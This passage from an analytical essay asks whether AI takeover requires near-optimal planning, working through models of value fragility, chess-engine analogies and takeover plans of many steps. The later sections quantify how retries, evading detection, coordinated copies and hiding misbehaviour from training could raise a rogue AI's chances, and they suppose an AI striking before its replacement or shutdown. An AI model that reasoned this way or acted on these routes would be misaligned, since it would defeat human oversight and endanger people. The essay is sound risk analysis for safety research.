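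The model also shows what separates a missing value from a small error. Carlsmith limits his agreement with the fragility argument to goals that give no significant weight to something exactly right. Suppose the AI does value farmland, but only 90% as much as panels. With constant returns for both, it still covers the entire island, because panels are always the better use of the next field. With diminishing returns for both, a little farmland is very valuable when there is hardly any left. If the AI's score is

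ln(panels) + w × ln(farmland)

then its ideal amount of farmland is 100w/(1 + w) km². An AI with w at 0.9 leaves 47 km², and even one with w at 0.25 leaves the 20 km² that people need. Only a weight near zero is disastrous. Grace's optimism about small errors is therefore justified in the second case but not in the first. An AI with constant returns might agree closely with people about small changes to the present mix of panels and farms, and still be completely wrong about an island with no farms.

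### Does worse judgement protect people?

The island example assumed that the AI's estimates were accurate. Suppose instead that they are off by about 1% of its best possible score. With diminishing returns, the AI can hardly tell whether 70 km² of panels is better or worse than 100 km², because the scores differ by only 0.7%. If it picks at random from that range, people go hungry two times out of three. Inaccuracy makes the outcome less predictable, and sometimes better, but it doesn't make the AI safe.

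We can get a more general answer from the normal model. Suppose the parcel company's program cares only about profit, and that across its plans profit and the welfare of the drivers have a correlation of −r, because some profit comes at the drivers' expense. If profit, welfare and the program's errors are all normal, and the errors are unrelated to welfare, the correlation between estimated profit and welfare is −rρ. The average welfare under the chosen plan, in standard deviations from that of a typical plan, is therefore

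−r × ρ × m(N)

Here are the results when r is 0.5, with both columns in standard deviations.

| Accuracy | Plans compared | Profit | Drivers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1,000 | +2.29 | −1.15 |
| 1 | 1,000 | +3.24 | −1.62 |
| 0.71 | 1,000,000 | +3.44 | −1.72 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | +4.86 | −2.43 |

When programs compare the same number of plans, a less accurate one does less harm to the drivers, in proportion to its accuracy. But a longer search can offset this, so the inaccurate program harms the drivers more when it compares a million plans than the accurate one does when it compares a thousand. The harm keeps growing as the search gets longer, even though the inaccurate program never gets near its optimum in relative terms.

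That harm is catastrophic only if people can't make up for the loss with something else. Extra electricity can't replace the last of the food, for example. But if profit and drivers' welfare mattered equally and were interchangeable, every row of the table would be an improvement. Fragility therefore requires that the ignored good is essential and that the agent keeps gaining by taking more of it. The agent's distance from its optimum is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

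Many people picture a misaligned AI as one that turns everything into paperclips, which meets both conditions. Carlsmith worries that this image makes fragility seem more obvious than it is. An AI that tries to be helpful and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those mean, might behave well under much stronger optimisation. Nobody has worked out in general how much optimisation it takes for similar values to lead to very different outcomes.

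He also notes that fragility applies to the AI's values as well as to people's. If an AI with slightly different values would find people's ideal future worthless, it has more reason to try to seize control, even if the attempt is risky.

### Goals about actions

In the more recent essay, Carlsmith accepts that an AI would create a roughly worthless world if it had slightly wrong long-term goals and optimised for them extremely hard. He also accepts that current techniques are unlikely to get an AI's long-term goals exactly right. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than a "sovereign" AI that would run the future without accepting correction.

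Such a refusal is a judgement about an action, not about the state of the world. An agent that wants fewer lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, and if so won't say it, even if honesty now will lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks AI systems should treat instructions in the same way, and that this leaves more room for error. Image classifiers process pictures in strange ways, and specially designed images can fool them, but they are often reliable enough to be useful. Similarly, an AI with alien motives only has to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

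People will still want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over months or years. Carlsmith doubts there is much commercial demand for AI that cares about all future galaxies, but even a limited long-term goal gives an AI a reason to look for ways around its rules. An AI that is forbidden to lie, for example, might look for a way to seize power without technically lying. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem.

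The size of the search also matters. Suppose the parcel program compares a million plans, of which 10,000 are seriously harmful, and a rule blocks 99.9% of the harmful ones. About ten get through. If harmful plans tend to be the most profitable, the program may well choose one of the ten. If it compared only a thousand plans, with the same proportion harmful, there would be about a 1% chance of any harmful plan getting through. So a rule that is safe for an AI with few options may fail for one with many. This is part of why Carlsmith wants to limit an AI's opportunities as well as its motives. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with alien motives to turn down power, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

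### What a realistic model would have to include

An island with two uses for land is much simpler than the real world. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, asks what a model would need before we could use it to judge whether strong optimisation leads to human extinction. The paper examines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", whose weak version holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will lead to the extinction of humanity. It takes no position on whether the law is true.

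The weak version of the claim is about the limit of extreme optimisation. For an agent with limited accuracy, we would need a quantitative version that estimates how much optimisation it takes to destroy what people value.

They set out a typical argument for the weak version in four steps:

1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of physics.
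2. An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also resist, which could give the AI a reason to kill them first.
4. A powerful enough AI can get around restrictions. It could act through people or organisations, build copies of itself, break the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

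A model that leaves out any of these steps can't test the argument. Kovarik and colleagues turn each step into a condition and add two more, one about realism and one about whether experts can solve the model. The island meets very few of these conditions.

| What the model needs | Does the island have it? |
|---|---|
| The things people value are made of simpler parts | No, farmland is a basic unit |
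| The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything | No, it can only change how it uses land |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Only if we count total famine |
| At least one of: other agents that react, self-copying, restrictions that are part of the environment, dynamics unknown to the designer | No |
| The designers tried to make it reasonably accurate | No |
| Experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal | Yes |

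Kovarik and colleagues also mention an earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. It formalises the idea that an AI that uses resources optimally can cause a catastrophe if its goal leaves out some human preferences. Like step 2 of the fragility argument, this result is about the optimum.

The condition that experts can solve the model conflicts with the others. The real world meets the conditions about complexity, but nobody can work out a near-optimal strategy for it. Each feature that makes a model more realistic also makes it harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the mechanism behind the risk, whether or not the risk is real.

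That may be too pessimistic about experiments. By their own account, a model that nobody can solve could still be useful for testing AI systems if it meets the other conditions. Simple models can also disprove sweeping claims. The island with constant returns refutes the idea that people are always safe when an AI falls 10% short of its optimum, and the island with diminishing returns refutes the idea that they never are. We can't learn from either island which kind of returns a real AI's goal would have.

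## Does overpowering humanity require near-optimal planning?

On the island, the islanders' fate depended on how close the AI got to its own ideal. The argument from superior planning has no such condition. It compares the AI with the people who might stop it:

1. Some AI systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
2. Control over people and resources would help with those goals, so these systems will try to get it.
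3. They will be better than people at the things that win such a contest, such as planning, persuasion and research.
4. The more capable side usually wins.
5. AI systems will therefore end up in control.

The AI therefore needs a lead over its opponents, not near-optimal plans. In the normal model, when a parcel program with an accuracy of 0.71 compares a million plans, the one it picks falls 29% short of the best on its list, on average. But about 94% of the time, that plan is more profitable than one picked by a human planner with an accuracy of 0.5 from a separate list of a thousand. Near-optimal planning also doesn't guarantee a lead, since two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

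Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's version of the argument as six claims about the years up to 2070. People will be able to build powerful enough AI agents, and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the wrong goals will be much easier to build than safe ones. Some of them will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Two of these claims depend on capability, since the agents must be powerful enough and their power-seeking must succeed on a global scale. Both set a threshold for capability that depends on how well people resist. Thorstad's criticism is mostly about goals, because an agent can find power useful without being willing to ruin humanity for it. He notes that critics can also question whether anyone could build such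 powerful systems by 2070.

### An imperfect engine that people can't beat

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligent AI to Stockfish, a chess program, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They couldn't predict Stockfish's moves in a game against them, because that would require being at least as good at chess, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as an AI that steers the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but people can be more confident that it will reach its goal.

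Stockfish wins without playing perfectly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything useful, while Black can safely move the king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends such games after 50 moves. Engines also make mistakes in seven-piece endgames, where perfect play is known. *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?* reports that studies of these endgames found a lot of room for improvement.

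Yet Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. In the Elo rating system, a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 818 points, that is about 0.99.

According to a commenter, Stockfish still misevaluates the blocked position because recognising such positions has not won enough games to justify the added complexity. Its developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games. Errors that rarely lose games therefore tend to remain. This is another reason why an agent's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how often it beats its opponents.

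### What chess leaves out

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that chess is a poor model of the world because both players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. A general, by contrast, doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are, and a biologist often has to run a slow experiment to find out whether an idea works.

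A chess engine such as Stockfish can misjudge a position, but it can compute exactly which position a move will produce. It can also try a move in simulation and take it back. An AI planning to bribe an official has no exact simulator of that official, and it can't take back the offer. The AI's lead over people could therefore be much smaller than Stockfish's.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* adds that an AI would have to deal with markets and societies that respond to its actions. But, like chaos, these responses make planning harder for people too, so they protect people only if they reduce the AI's lead, for example by making the outcome depend more on luck.

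Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Understanding AI points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but political leaders kept control of the war effort. Their ideas were useful only to someone who could pay for uranium enrichment or intercept German messages.

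In chess, we can measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal calculated a one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish from equal positions, then asked how large a head start would be needed. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post describes LeelaQueenOdds, an engine that starts without its queen. Its rating on the website Lichess is between about 2,000 and 2,900, depending on how much time the players have. Even at 2,000, it would have an expected score of 0.91 against a player rated 1,600.

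LeelaQueenOdds does this by setting problems that people tend to get wrong, which it learned by training against a model of strong human players, who make mistakes. An engine that assumes perfect replies finds no good way to attack when it is a queen down, so it plays too cautiously. The best way to beat people can therefore differ from the best play against a perfect opponent.

A person can also easily avoid losing to a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing its moves. *Understanding AI* argues that people could defend themselves against a rogue AI in much the same way. The gap that matters is then between the rogue AI and people advised by the second-best AI, and it may be small if rival companies are only a few months apart.

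### How large could the lead be?

Grace thinks there is probably a lot of room to improve on human performance, but that this isn't obvious. Forks may already be 95% as good as they could be, in which case even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good. However, she expects more room for improvement in contests, where being slightly better than an opponent can be very valuable. For example, a lawyer can win most cases without being twice as good as the other side's lawyer.

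If both sides in a conflict can improve, their relative strength may stay the same. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers. This possibility is reassuring only if people have AI systems of similar quality that are really on their side.

Her objection about the source of human power is harder to answer. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from other people's accumulated knowledge and from a society that lets many people work together. An AI as clever as one human, without that knowledge and society, might do little better than Alice.

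Even with access to modern knowledge, an AI that is somewhat cleverer than any human is still only one worker. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of society's technology, but not technology that is twice as good. An AI might not even get the larger share, because its wages would probably go to its owner and people could deny it legal rights and positions of authority.

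In some tasks, however, an AI that overtakes the best human also overtakes all of society. If the hardest mathematics problem that anyone can solve is at level 9, the first AI to solve one at level 10 has done both. Chess may be similar. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* includes an offer to bet its author's life savings that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would beat all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. But nobody has run that match, and most of the work in a takeover would be more like the Manhattan Project than chess.

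AI systems could also form a society of their own. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* considers an AI that is no cleverer than a person but can do anything a person could do by working remotely. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the post estimates that the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers.

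This answers Grace's point about scale without requiring any single copy to plan better than a human. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and working together. But the figure depends on uncertain estimates of computing costs. The argument also assumes that the copies share a goal and coordinate against people, when most might just do the work their owners assign. Grace therefore treats the amount of AI labour devoted to seizing power as an open empirical question. A group of systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

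She also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. The income figure is weak evidence about conflict, though, because most people are not trying to take anything from those who are less intelligent, and laws stop them if they do.

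### Agents that only roughly pursue a goal

Grace thinks that many useful AI systems may be far from perfect maximisers. She imagines a robot with a huge set of rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that could reliably tidy a house without looking for new ways to keep houses tidy. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage, companies also have a reason to avoid building them, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

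The imperfection of AI systems as maximisers is a good reason to doubt that every capable system would try to seize power, but a weaker reason to think an agent that tried would fail. Humans are also far from perfect maximisers, and some have conquered large parts of the world. An AI would need only enough persistence to keep working on a plan and look for another way when something goes wrong.

Some of the formal work on power-seeking seems to require optimal planning. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, which shows that for most ways of assigning rewards, in a technical sense of "most", the best policy tends to keep an agent's options open. Since an agent that has been switched off has no options left, optimal agents would tend to avoid being switched off. The theorem covers only agents that choose optimally, so it doesn't apply directly to agents with limited accuracy.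 However, even a mediocre planner can work out that it won't achieve much after someone switches it off. That doesn't mean it would disempower humanity to prevent this, and Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't show it would.

### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields, but they doubt that it would have much of an advantage in long-range strategy. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its merits as soon as it is finished, but they can't judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

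One argument compares two hypothetical companies. The first has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI systems run all of the second. The AI engineers would give both a great advantage over today's companies. Replacing the human chief executive would add much less, because long-range forecasts quickly become little better than simple rules of thumb, partly due to chaos. On this argument, AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were much more useful in several key fields than systems with only short-term ones. Otherwise, people using AI with short-term goals could keep up.

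Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors scored about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above average.

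A comment on the essay calls this its weakest point. Leaders also need experience and abilities that the tests don't measure, and companies choose their leaders imperfectly. The commenter thinks that high pay and above-average scores may even be signs that ability matters. That seems fair, because when a job requires several strengths, the people who get it usually won't be the best at any one of them, even if each matters a great deal.

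Barak and Edelman also give a reason why training might not produce good long-range planners. Suppose an AI gets a reward only when it completes a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. It completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts, so on the longer task it would have almost no successes to learn from. They wrote this in the days of GPT-3, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps. Developers can also reward progress along the way. The commenter adds that models trained only to predict the next word understand a good deal about how events unfold over long periods.

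Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, marketing and parts of scientific research. The best reply to them is that an AI with those skills might need only an ordinary strategy, which it could revise as events unfolded, even if brilliant ten-year strategies are impossible. The commenter shares their doubts that an AI could outwit humanity with an elaborate long-range plan, but still takes the risk of a takeover seriously. If AI systems are much better than people at short tasks, people will need other AI systems to monitor them, and those systems might join the takeover.

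That reply depends on whether people can trust their own AI systems. If they can, Barak and Edelman's human-led company could match its rival by hiring equally good AI engineers. Grace thinks an independent AI would still have an advantage in fast-moving situations, where consulting a person takes too long. People with good tools would be at less of a disadvantage in large projects that leave time for consultation.

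### A plan with many steps

In a simple model of how reliable a planner has to be, a takeover plan has k steps, such as raising money, copying the AI to hidden servers and recruiting helpers. Each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ends the plan, so the whole plan succeeds with probability p^k.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
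| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A planner must be about 97% reliable at each step to have an even chance of completing a 20-step plan, but only about 87% reliable for a five-step plan. An AI that knows its judgement is poor therefore has a good reason to choose a short, simple plan, even if a perfect planner could do better with a longer one.

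The figures also depend on who is resisting. If each step were a contest in which the AI had Stockfish's rating lead over the best human, and its expected score were its chance of winning, it would complete 20 steps about 84% of the time. If people had help from an AI only 100 rating points weaker than the rogue AI, the rogue AI would win each step 64% of the time and would win 20 in a row about once in 7,500 attempts. This is the strongest support for Understanding AI's argument about the second-best AI.

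Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can make a long plan look less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose we don't know how reliable an AI is, and its chance of completing each step is equally likely to be 99% or 81%. The average is 90%, and multiplying that over 20 steps gives a 12% chance of completing them all, but the true chance is about 42%. Nearly all of that comes from the 99% case. People who estimate the risk by multiplying a long list of probabilities can make this mistake if the same unknown fact affects every step.

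### Retries, detection and copies

The model so far also assumes that a single failure ends the plan, but an AI that fails to break into one server can often try another. If it can try each step twice, a success rate of 90% becomes 99%, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. These figures assume that the two attempts are independent, and a second attempt doesn't help if both fail for the same reason.

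People may also notice a failure and stop the plan. Let d be the chance that they do so after any one failure, and suppose the AI can otherwise keep trying. Its chance of eventually completing a step is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

Here are its chances of completing all 20 steps.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Every failure stops the plan | Half do | One in 10 does | One in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
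| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 15% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% | 34% | 80% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

An AI that fails at half its attempts, but whose failures end the plan only 1% of the time, is as likely to complete the plan as an AI that succeeds at 99% of its attempts but whose first failure ends the plan. So an inaccurate planner can succeed if its mistakes do little to set back the plan and are hard to notice. Good monitoring can offset much of the AI's skill. The table overstates the AI's chances if retries take a long time or mistakes cause permanent damage.

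In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, one participant doubted that AI systems could hide their misbehaviour almost perfectly, and expected some of it to come to light and alarm people. Another replied that developers might train the AI until the visible problem disappeared. The AI might then learn to behave well, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of misbehaviour that people catch. In the second case, training against each failure that people noticed would make the next one harder to detect.

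Many copies of an AI could also make separate attempts. If each has a 12% chance, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. If the plan depends on a belief about computer security that has a 12% chance of being true, all ten copies will succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 12%.

A failed attempt can also make people more cautious. Suppose the ten copies try one after another, and the first failure leads to security measures that lower the chance of success at each step from 90% to 80%. Each later attempt then has only about a 1% chance of completing all 20 steps, and the overall chance falls from 73% to about 21%. The copies would do better to wait and act together. Cold Takes compares this with a revolution, in which people who have seemed peaceful start fighting once they see an opportunity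 to win. There may be warning signs, but people might not have enough time to act on them.

### How a failed plan can do harm

An AI that is too inaccurate to take over the world can still do great damage by trying. Suppose its plan has 20 steps, and the tenth is to disable a country's power grid. If each step has a 90% chance of success and any failure ends the plan, the AI has a 12% chance of taking control but a 35% chance of disabling the grid. Most attempts that disable the grid would therefore fail to give the AI control.

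Inaccuracy can also lead an AI to attempt a takeover it would otherwise avoid. Grace points out that taking over the world is extremely expensive and difficult, so for most goals it isn't worth considering. Suppose an AI values control at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 0.3. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30%. If each of the 20 steps has a 90% chance of success, its real chance is 12%, and it should cooperate. But if it thinks each step has a 95% chance, it estimates its overall chance at 36% and goes ahead.

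The optimiser's curse makes this kind of error more likely if the AI compares thousands of ways to seize power. The AI would also have no record of earlier takeovers to correct its estimates against. It might also act too soon because it expected its developers to replace it with a stronger model with different goals. Even a small chance of success could then look better than waiting.

More accurate judgement would make this AI safer at first, because it would recognise that a takeover would probably fail. But accuracy also makes its plans more likely to work. Once the real chance of success at each step rises above about 94%, the AI's chance of completing all 20 steps exceeds 30%, which makes an attempt worthwhile given its preferences.
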